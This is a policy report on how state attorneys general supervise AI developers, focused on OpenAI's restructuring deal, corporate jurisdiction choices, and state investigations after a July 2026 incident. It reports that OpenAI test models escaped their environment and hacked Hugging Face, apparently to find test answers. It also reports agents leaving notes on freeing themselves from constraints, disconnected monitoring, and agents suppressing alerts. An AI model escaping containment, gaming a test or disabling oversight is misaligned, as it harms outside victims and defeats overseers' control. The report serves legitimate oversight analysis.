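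Suppose the old terms had limited investors' total earnings to a hypothetical $2 trillion. If OpenAI ends up worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets about $20 billion on the old terms and $260 billion on the new ones. If OpenAI ends up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets about $8 trillion on the old terms and $2.6 trillion on the new ones. The new deal would then be much better for the nonprofit in ordinary futures, but much worse if AGI makes the company enormously valuable, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

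A warrant gives the nonprofit extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make up some of the difference. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, even though its safety committee is supposed to be willing to stop a release.

In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition cited evidence from the Musk v. Altman trial in asking Bonta to reopen the deal (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition said the evidence showed OpenAI's leaders judging the company's structure by their personal gain. It also said that text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives raised the question of whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI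 sold shares to the public.

This is an advocacy group's account of a trial, and OpenAI's lawyers would describe the same messages differently. But the coalition's charge that OpenAI may have withheld important facts from Bonta matters legally, because his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out nothing material to his review. He also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transaction was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. If OpenAI left out material facts or that assurance was false, he could argue that his promise no longer holds. Undoing the transaction after investors had traded on it would still be extremely difficult, and would become harder as OpenAI sold more shares.

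Jennings and Bonta replied that they had kept the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI had proposed to remove it from the business altogether, but the nonprofit ended up with the power to choose the directors and stop a dangerous release. Jennings had also hired the investment bank Moelis as her own financial adviser, so she didn't depend entirely on OpenAI's numbers. She warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", and Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI".

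The best support for the AGs comes from people who had opposed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. That is a real achievement for two state offices, but the improvement is measured against a plan that OpenAI had chosen as the starting point. The deal left the nonprofit with less control than it had before anyone proposed a change, when it managed the whole business.

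### The deal after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The first attorneys general to act publicly were 15 Republicans who apparently had no part in the restructuring deal. On August 3, they warned Altman to preserve OpenAI's records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*).

Bonta had announced a formal investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarizing a Politico story, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". If so, the regular contact he had negotiated may have helped him early on, out of public view. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,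 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November.

Bonta based the lawsuit on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the 2025 agreement. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those laws on its first page, and its opening paragraphs don't mention the agreement. Bonta could have brought the same claims against a developer that had never been a charity. The only visible sign of OpenAI's unusual structure is that he sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company.

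There are good legal reasons for this choice. The unfair competition law provides for civil penalties, which the agreement doesn't. To show that the nonprofit had failed in its duties, Bonta would probably need evidence of what its directors knew and why they didn't act. The committee's clearest power is to halt the release of a model, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Its broader authority covers safety practices in "model development", so Bonta could have argued that it should have stepped in. That case would be harder to make, and it might have embarrassed him, since he had approved a structure that relied on the committee.

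The complaint's allegations that OpenAI withheld information are more damaging to the deal. OpenAI had agreed to quarterly meetings and "timely information about its operations". According to Bonta, it then answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, though it told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, the access Bonta negotiated failed when he most needed it.

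Delaware moved more slowly in public. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2, the day before the general election, that Jennings's office had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. A subpoena doesn't require her to show that OpenAI has broken any of the 2025 conditions, so serving one falls well short of enforcing them. According to Not For Private Gain, the deal already entitled her office to regular meetings with senior executives and members of the nonprofit's board. The subpoena suggests either that she hadn't learned enough from those meetings or that she wanted documents she could use in court.

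### Approving once and supervising for years

An attorney general has a big advantage while she is reviewing a transaction, because the company wants an answer and has to persuade her. Once she has given her answer, the burden is on her to find a violation, decide to act on it and persuade a judge.

Suppose a lawsuit would delay OpenAI's restructuring at a cost of $10 billion, and the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AG will sue. The expected cost of the threat is $5 billion, so the company should accept any conditions that cost less than that. Now suppose the deal has closed, and breaking one of the conditions would save the company $5 billion. The AG discovers the breach half the time, sues over half of the breaches she discovers, and wins 40 percent of those lawsuits. The chance that the company pays a penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent, so the penalty would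 have to be more than $50 billion to make the breach unprofitable.

The numbers are invented, and companies often keep promises because their directors think they should or fear bad publicity. But the example shows why a company might agree to strict terms that it doesn't expect anyone to enforce strictly.

An attorney general regains some leverage whenever the company needs her again. A stock market listing, though an obvious occasion for this, doesn't by itself require OpenAI to give Bonta 21 days' notice. The company would have to notify him only if the share sale also changed who controlled it, altered its mission or reduced the nonprofit's rights. EyesOnOpenAI wanted Bonta to act before a listing.

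Supervision also requires staff with the expertise to ask the right questions. Under the agreement, Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require notice. He could bill OpenAI for a banker to study a merger, for example, but not for an engineer to study why a test environment failed. He has been adding technical expertise of his own through a new AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

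The notice rules have the same bias toward corporate events. OpenAI must warn Bonta three weeks before it moves its headquarters out of California, but the agreement doesn't specifically require it to tell him when it loses control of a model. He could have asked for prompt reports of every such incident in October 2025, when OpenAI badly wanted to close the deal and the condition would have been a small burden. A year later, he complained to a court that OpenAI wouldn't give him the full list.

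## How companies choose which state governs them

California's attorney general (AG), Rob Bonta, got OpenAI to promise to keep its headquarters in California, though the company could in principle move them. Companies choose where to incorporate and where to put their offices, and they can threaten to change either to get friendlier law or friendlier officials, a practice known as jurisdiction shopping. How much an AI developer gains from this depends on whether a state's power comes from the company's charter, offices or customers, because a company can move its charter in a few months but can hardly move its customers at all.

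### Charter, headquarters and customers

The state of incorporation issues a company's charter, the document that legally creates it, and the company doesn't need any employees there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply that state's law to disputes among the company's directors, managers and shareholders, wherever it operates. A company that moves its charter from Delaware to Nevada therefore gets Nevada's rules on when shareholders can sue directors. It also escapes the Delaware attorney general's rarely used power to ask a judge to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its privileges. But Ohio's consumer protection law would still apply if the company's chatbot misled a teenager there.

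A state has more practical power over a company headquartered there. The engineers, executives and records are in the state, so its attorney general can compel testimony more easily, and unhappy employees are more likely to know which officials to contact. Courts in the home state can also hear claims about what the company did elsewhere. A developer that moved all its offices from San Francisco to Austin would escape most of California's additional power over it, along with the state's taxes and employment law. It would still be accountable to California's attorney general for what its products did to Californians.

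Companies have the least control over where their users and victims live. Florida and Texas sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, although the company is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Another 42 states joined New York's subpoena. To avoid one of these states, OpenAI would have to stop serving its residents. Pornhub did this in Texas in 2024 over an age-verification law, but OpenAI could hardly do the same when it wants ChatGPT in every office and school.

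Models that a developer runs only internally have no customers, so unless a state has passed a statute covering them, the state where the developer is headquartered may be the only one well placed to find out what is happening.

Charities are harder to move than ordinary companies. A state can supervise a nonprofit that is incorporated there, as Delaware does with OpenAI's, or one that operates there, as California does. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI accepted that its nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California". If OpenAI tried to move those assets elsewhere, the Attorney General could ask a judge to stop the transfer, so OpenAI would want his consent first.

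The agreement requires OpenAI only to give notice before moving its headquarters, and it doesn't list moving the for-profit company's charter to another state. The nonprofit would remain under Delaware's supervision even if the company it controls became a Nevada corporation.

The boundary between these powers is open to dispute. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its opponents had contested the internal affairs doctrine and the choice between California and Delaware law, but it did not address their arguments.

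### The debate over competition for charters

Law professors have argued for fifty years about whether it is good for states to compete for incorporations. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a race for the bottom. Managers usually decide where a company incorporates, and Delaware earns fees when they choose it. Its legislators and judges therefore have a reason to favor managers over shareholders, and other states have to follow or lose business. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

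Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if a state let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies would find it harder to raise money and be easier to take over, and their managers might lose their jobs. Managers who understood this would choose states whose law investors liked. In 1985 Roberta Romano added that Delaware is a safer choice because it depends on fees from companies and so is unlikely to ruin its own law.

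Later evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found that between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, as Winter would predict. Guhan Subramanian then found that the advantage held only for smaller companies and had disappeared by the late 1990s. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that states with more laws against hostile takeovers were better at keeping local companies, which seems closer to Cary's view, since those laws protect managers.

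Nevada is a useful test because its law is unusually protective of directors. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct. But the law may not cause these errors, since careless companies may prefer Nevada. Ofer Eldar also found no sign that the law reduced the value of companies there.

All of these studies are about what happens to shareholders. For AI safety we also need to know what happens to everyone else, and Winter's argument gives little reason to think they would be protected. Suppose a developer saves $200 million by skipping safety tests, and that skipping them adds $1 billion in expected harm. If victims will recover only $50 million, the shareholders come out $150 million ahead. Investors then have no financial reason to object to a law that makes this easier.

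Corporate law is a small part of what protects people outside a company, but it affects whether directors fear a lawsuit for ignoring danger. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker for failing to monitor food safety before a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder in an AI developer could try a similar claim over ignored safety failures. The claim would be hard to win in Delaware and probably harder in Nevada, where the shareholder would generally have to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

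### Delaware's financial interest

According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), more than 2.28 million companies and other legal entities had their legal home in Delaware at the end of 2025. That is more than two for every resident. These entities' taxes and fees help the state do without a sales tax.

Bouthier (2026), in *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy*, estimates that Delaware depends on incorporations for more than a third of its operating budget. The share is slightly lower in the May 2026 forecast by the state's revenue council, DEFAC (2026), where franchise taxes and related business fees make up about $2.11 billion of $7.0 billion, or 30 percent. Adding unclaimed property, such as uncashed dividends, raises the share to about 36 percent. Delaware collects much of that property because so many companies incorporate there.

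A single AI developer contributes almost none of this revenue. Delaware caps the franchise tax at $250,000 a year, even for the largest corporations, so losing OpenAI's charter would cost the state about one dollar in every 28,000 it collects. Officials have more reason to fear that other companies would follow.

Delaware officials have shown how much they worry about companies leaving. In March 2026 Michael Houghton, a former chairman of the revenue council, questioned why the state hadn't released new franchise data. Governor Matt Meyer removed him from the council days after the press reported his concerns, according to WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers for the first time*. Houghton is apparently the Wilmington lawyer who funded a group supporting Attorney General Kathleen Jennings. When the state released the data in May, Secretary of State Charuni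 Patibanda-Sanchez blamed critics for "misinformation" and wanted Delaware to speak "in one informed voice".

Jennings does not collect the franchise tax or write corporate law. But an AG known for harassing companies could expect complaints from the governor, the legislature and the Wilmington lawyers whose income depends on incorporations. There is no evidence that such pressure changed her decisions about OpenAI. She also has some protection when she uses her powers over charities, because few ordinary companies would see a dispute over a nonprofit's assets as a threat to themselves.

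### Senate Bill 21

Fear of losing companies can lead a state to change its laws, as it did in Delaware. In January 2024 a judge on the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware. In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which made its corporate law friendlier to founders and other controlling shareholders.

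Delaware's SB 21 mainly changed how courts treat conflicts of interest. Suppose a founder controls an AI company and wants it to buy a startup that he also owns. Before the bill, he generally needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and the other shareholders to avoid a court's strictest review. Now one of the two is usually enough, though he still needs both if he is buying out the other shareholders. Musk was on both sides of such a deal in February 2026, when SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, but by then neither company was incorporated in Delaware.

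SB 21 also limited which company records shareholders can inspect, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. This could matter more for AI safety than the rules on conflicts of interest. A shareholder who suspects that directors ignored a warning about a dangerous model will often need emails to prove it, and SB 21 makes them harder to get.

Spotlight Delaware reports that Meyer, legislative leaders and lawyers for corporations backed SB 21 as a "course correction" after court rulings they thought had gone too far. Critics, including law professors and lawyers for pension funds, called it a "billionaires bill". The law firm Potter Anderson, which represented the state when a shareholder challenged SB 21, acknowledges that supporters had stressed the need to protect franchise revenue.

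On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. The court also allowed it to apply retroactively (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*).

Few companies had left Delaware when the bill passed. The consulting firm Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts a net loss of 11 large public companies between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025. At $250,000 in franchise tax each, Delaware had lost at most $2.75 million a year. Legislators rewrote the rules for every Delaware corporation because they feared more companies would leave. Companies can therefore change a state's law without leaving in large numbers, though the legislators' fear may have been reasonable and the old rulings may have been wrong.

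### Nevada and Texas as rivals

From January 2024 to July 1, 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million moved their charters out of Delaware, and five moved in, according to Analysis Group. About 3,600 American companies of that size trade on the two main stock exchanges, so the number that left is relatively small.

Of the larger US-incorporated companies that went public in the first half of 2026, 87 percent were Delaware companies, up from 77 percent in 2025. Delaware's share by market value was only 7 percent, because SpaceX listed as a Texas company at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. But Delaware caps its tax, so SpaceX would have paid the state no more than a much smaller company would.

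Nevada and Texas compete with Delaware in different ways. Nevada offers strong protection for directors and low fees. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) describes a drug company that pays Delaware $200,000 a year and would pay Nevada $650. However, Nevada still has no permanent business court, and voters would have to approve one. Texas has had a business court since 2024 and would like companies to bring offices and jobs as well as charters.

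Texas also lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the shares, before they can sue on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's listing price, a 3 percent stake would cost about $53 billion. If SpaceX set the maximum requirement, almost nobody except a giant fund could sue its directors for mishandling an AI risk.

Recent evidence partly supports Winter's view that investors discipline managers. In June 2026 shareholders of the aircraft maker Archer Aviation rejected a move to Texas, with only 31 percent in favor. But in half of the 12 moves out of Delaware that Analysis Group lists for early 2026, one shareholder held more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell had 78 percent of the votes at Dell Technologies, so the other shareholders couldn't have stopped its move to Texas. The law firm Foley & Lardner found that most public companies proposing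 to move between January 2024 and March 2026 were technology companies controlled by a founder or other shareholder.

Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law professor, thinks the departures pose little threat to Delaware. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman partly disagree, as Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026) reports. One of their reasons is that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz left and urged others to do the same. The firm has worked to weaken state control over companies in a second way, as a main donor to Leading the Future, which wants one national AI framework in place of state rules.

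A state that is friendly to companies can also become less so. In November 2026, Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, and a Democratic attorney general. Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) predicted that technology founders would lose influence there. A company that moved to Texas for its politics may now lose the advantage it sought.

### Where the AI developers are

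| Developer | State of incorporation | Headquarters | Specially placed AGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware, for both the nonprofit and the company | San Francisco | Delaware and California, through charity oversight |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | Delaware and California, but without charity powers over the company |
| xAI | Nevada at its founding. Its parent, SpaceX, is a Texas company | Starbase, Texas (SpaceX) | Texas |
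| Google | Delaware | Mountain View, California | Delaware and California, without charity powers |
| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Delaware and California, without charity powers |

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have a home-state connection to four of the five developers, but that connection gave them a say in the governance of only one, OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make its directors weigh its public purpose.

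Google and Meta could probably leave Delaware more easily than OpenAI could. Their founders control most of the votes, whereas a nonprofit controls OpenAI and has to consider its mission. Delaware's SB 21 gave founders a reason to stay by relaxing the rules for controlling shareholders.

### xAI's use of Nevada

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's legal form for companies with a public purpose. By May 2024 xAI had given up that status, a change CNBC revealed in August 2025. Between those dates, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

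OpenAI spent a year negotiating with two attorneys general before it could restructure, whereas xAI needed only its owners' approval to drop its public purpose. The main reason for the difference is that xAI was never a charity, not that it chose Nevada. A Delaware public benefit corporation can also drop its purpose by a shareholder vote, without asking the attorney general, unless its charter makes this harder. Nevada did offer xAI other advantages, including lower fees and less risk of lawsuits against its directors.

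Incorporating in Nevada didn't protect xAI from other states. California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model, and xAI had to go to court to challenge California's law on training data. Becoming part of a Texas company hasn't changed the basis for Bonta's investigation, since Californians can still use Grok and appear in its images.

### OpenAI's reported talk of leaving California

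In September 2025, while Bonta was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California. According to SFist (2025), the report relied on unnamed sources and described leaving as a "last-ditch" option if regulators blocked the restructuring. OpenAI denied the report, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). Both accounts could be accurate, because executives can discuss an option without planning to use it.

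The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* explains that about $19 billion in funding depended on the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to consider drastic steps. But moving its headquarters would have solved very little. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could have kept his charity powers for as long as the nonprofit did business or held assets in the state, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings would have kept hers wherever the offices were. Leaving during a review would also have looked like an attempt to take charitable assets out of an attorney general's reach, which might have provoked the lawsuit OpenAI wanted to avoid.

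A threat can work politically even if it would fail legally. Seven weeks after the Journal's report, Bonta signed the agreement in which OpenAI promised to stay. It is unclear whether the reported discussions made him more willing to settle, since he would already have known that OpenAI was a large employer.

### When a threat to leave is credible

A company gains from leaving a state only if the oversight it escapes costs more than the move. Suppose California's oversight costs a developer $400 million a year. Moving its charter from Delaware to Nevada would save none of that. Moving its headquarters might save 15 percent, or $60 million a year, but if 500 researchers then quit and each costs $2 million to replace, the company would need almost 17 years to recover the $1 billion. Leaving the California market might save $360 million a year, but if Californians provide 12 percent of the company's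 $20 billion in annual US revenue, it would lose $2.4 billion in revenue each year.

These numbers are invented, but the cost of losing staff is probably the most important one in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. An OpenAI researcher who didn't want to move to Texas could stay in San Francisco and join Anthropic.

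A company can reduce the cost of relocating by moving its headquarters mostly on paper. Tesla moved its official headquarters to Austin in 2021, then named Palo Alto its engineering headquarters two years later. But an AI developer that left its engineers in California would also leave behind the witnesses, the records and most of the business activity that California regulates, so it would escape less oversight than it would by moving its operations.

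Data centers do little to tie a company to California, because developers have put some of their largest ones elsewhere. OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. While a company is choosing a site, states compete for the investment, and it can ask for tax breaks and quick permits. Once the company has spent billions on buildings and power lines that it can't move, the state has the stronger bargaining position. Threats to leave are therefore most credible for projects that a company hasn't yet built. An AG may also find these threats the hardest to judge, because the state sees no visible loss when a data center is built elsewhere.

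Developers can also ask Congress to displace state law altogether, which would free them from state rules without moving any employees. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, law scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) argues that states lack the resources for corporate oversight and that a federal charter should replace state incorporation for frontier AI developers. This goes further than Cary's minimum standards. A federal charter would end the competition between Delaware, Nevada and Texas for these companies, but it would also let a developer concentrate all its lobbying on one authority.

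### When one state sets the standard for the country

Competition between states can also make rules stricter everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers wanted to sell in California and found it expensive to build different cars for different states, so many buyers elsewhere got cleaner cars too. This happens only when a state's market is too big to abandon and following its rule everywhere costs companies less than treating its residents differently.

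Rules about how developers build powerful models fit these conditions well. A developer trains a model once and can't test it for dangerous abilities on behalf of Californians alone. If California requires a safety plan for the model, people in Wyoming benefit too. OpenAI's agreement with Bonta works the same way, because the company's safety committee can halt a release worldwide.

Rules about chatbots are much easier to confine to one state than rules about catastrophic risks. A company can check a user's location and show warnings or require proof of age only in states that mandate them. The California effect is therefore likely to be stronger for catastrophic risks than for the harms to children that attorneys general have pursued most often. That would partly make up for attorneys general's weak incentive to look for dangers that haven't hurt anyone.

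There is some sign that AI rules are already spreading from one state to another. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she presented the amended law as building on California's SB 53. But weak rules can spread in the same way. California's legislators dropped mandatory outside audits from SB 53 under industry pressure, and a developer that wins such a concession in California may not have to fight for it again in New York.

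## What investigators learned after the Hugging Face attack

A state with strict rules for AI developers still has to find out when one of them does something dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED. OpenAI didn't have to report the attack under California's law on frontier developers, which covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm.

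An attorney general (AG) has a much harder time learning about an incident like this than about a harmful chatbot, because no parent or customer sees it happen. The danger came from experiments that OpenAI ran inside its own network, partly on a model it hadn't released.

### The states' response

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. The table lists the main steps that states then took in public.

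| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Fifteen AGs write to OpenAI | 13 |
| August 24 | Alabama announces a subpoena | 34 |
| September 28 | Florida asks a court to restrict OpenAI's model development, partly because of the attack | 69 |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena | 71 |
| By November 2 | Delaware serves a subpoena | up to 104 |
| November 16 | California sues | 118 |

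In their letter, the 15 AGs, all Republicans, demanded that OpenAI preserve eleven kinds of records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing from retaliation, and stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They warned that a court could penalize OpenAI for losing evidence, but the letter couldn't force the company to stop the tests.

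Stopping the tests might not have made anyone safer. OpenAI runs them to measure how dangerous its models are, and a developer that dropped them but kept training would have equally capable models and know less about them. The AGs partly allowed for this by asking for a halt only until OpenAI could show that it tested in "a controlled and responsible way". They didn't explain what evidence would be enough, and most of their offices would probably have struggled to judge what OpenAI gave them.

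Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had signed the letter and three weeks later became the first to announce a subpoena over the attack. His office wanted to know whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm that follows attorneys general for its corporate clients, took the investigation as a sign that states were taking the lead. But term limits prevented Marshall from seeking reelection in 2026, so his successor will have to decide what to do with whatever OpenAI hands over.

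California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. He said developers whose models carry out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable" (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). According to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, the subpoena was part of a broader investigation of the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models.

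Bonta sued on November 16, thirteen days after he won re-election, so the lawsuit itself can't have helped his campaign. That is some evidence against the idea that AGs time their cases to appeal to voters, but it isn't strong, because the investigation and subpoena had already put him in the news before the election.

### California's claims

Bonta relies on two laws. California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive. In the complaint, which the California Department of Justice published, he alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and put the models in a flawed test environment, despite assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored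 or missed signs that its agents had already got out.

Consumer protection law barely covers models that a developer runs only internally, but OpenAI had publicly described how it tested its models, so Bonta could compare those statements with its conduct. He would have a much weaker case against a developer that had promised nothing. Other companies may respond to the lawsuit by testing more carefully, but they may also say less about their testing.

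Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". OpenAI could reply that its models broke into particular companies' computers, and that those companies can each sue for their own losses. Bonta's best answer is probably that the nuisance is the continuing danger, not any one break-in. A factory that stores explosives carelessly beside a town can be a nuisance before anything explodes, and almost everyone now depends on computers that an escaped model could attack.

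If the danger is the nuisance, the number of incidents matters a lot, because many escapes are harder to attribute to bad luck than one. Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He says the figure is OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of its agents in testing. He alleges that the agents' other targets included foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own systems, where they obtained administrator-level access.

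Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those profits will be hard to calculate because an internal test earns no money by itself.

He also seeks civil penalties. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

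The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by giving thin answers to the subpoenas and refusing to describe every incident. A company can have decent reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of a break-in might expose weaknesses the victim hasn't fixed. Companies also often take months to collect records for a large investigation, and Bonta sued only 47 days after the September 30 subpoena. These reasons wouldn't excuse refusing to list the incidents at all, if OpenAI did that.

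Suing gives Bonta a better way to get the records. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and the judge already handling the case can punish a party that refuses.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals. The company also said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office, but this seems to conflict with Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

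The point about other labs raises a fair question about how evenly Bonta enforces the law, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people. It may even help Bonta, because if every lab knew that models under test might escape, OpenAI can't easily argue that it had no warning. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that people at the company worked on the problem of models hacking their way through the infrastructure around them. Herbert-Voss also called it a "really difficult problem to defend against", which supports OpenAI, because a company can take reasonable care and still fail to prevent a danger it foresaw.

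On November 22, Bonta wrote in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit was then six days old, and no court had tested his allegations.

### Where the information came from

Hugging Face, rather than any state, discovered the attack, and the FBI heard about it before OpenAI realized what its agent had done, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face and OpenAI then published accounts, and reporters learned more from people who knew how OpenAI trained its models. The 15 AGs came last and, as Mack noted, presented their allegations as drawn from public reporting and technical findings.

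The most damaging part of the AGs' letter, a list of earlier warning signs, came from Reuters. It reported that one agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. Without sources willing to talk to Reuters, the AGs would have had much less reason to think that OpenAI should have anticipated the accident.

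The states were also lucky that the victim was Hugging Face, whose engineers could recognize an attack by AI agents, stop it and publish a technical timeline. A school district or a small clinic might never have noticed the attack. By September 30, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations because of "misaligned activity" by its models, according to Duball. Some of them may not have known about the activity until they received the notice.

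Even a state inspector stationed at OpenAI might have missed the attack. Bonta alleges, based on OpenAI's account, that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. An official who depends on a developer's records can't know more than the developer has recorded. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. To reliably know what happened, an AG therefore needs developers to monitor their models properly and share what they find.

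The AGs' dependence on disclosure also has the bad effect of exposing the companies that disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly reported containment failures when KQED wrote about the attack in July. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no failures, or may not have reported them. Bonta has built much of his case on things that OpenAI published or told his office, so a rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose.

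A judge could weaken that conclusion by treating concealment as much worse than the incident itself. This would work only if the concealed incidents eventually came to light, and the states would again need victims, reporters or employees to reveal them.

### Employees as sources

Employees can know about a danger before anyone outside the company is hurt. Alabama Attorney General Marshall sought this knowledge in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which ordered OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of its model testing, and to produce the related documents.

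This may be the most useful of the subpoena's 16 requests, because it would give Alabama a list of witnesses who understand the technology and had doubts before the attack. It also makes OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics. An employee who raised a worry with a manager last spring may not want to be on a list that the company's lawyers send to Alabama. The 15 AGs anticipated part of this problem when they demanded that OpenAI not punish people for reporting harmful activities.

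About two months after that letter, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. Duball reported that one of the three had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that took part in reviews of the attack. A spokesperson said that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information" and broken company policies. Even if OpenAI is right about its policies, its other employees could decide that talking about safety to outsiders, including state investigators, is risky.

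### Lawyers and technical staff

The first page of California's complaint lists eight staff lawyers besides Bonta, and no outside law firm. Other people may have helped, but eight is a small team for a case against one of the world's richest AI companies. It is about 0.6 percent of the roughly 1,300 lawyers in Bonta's office. An office with 150 lawyers that committed the same share would have one lawyer on the case.

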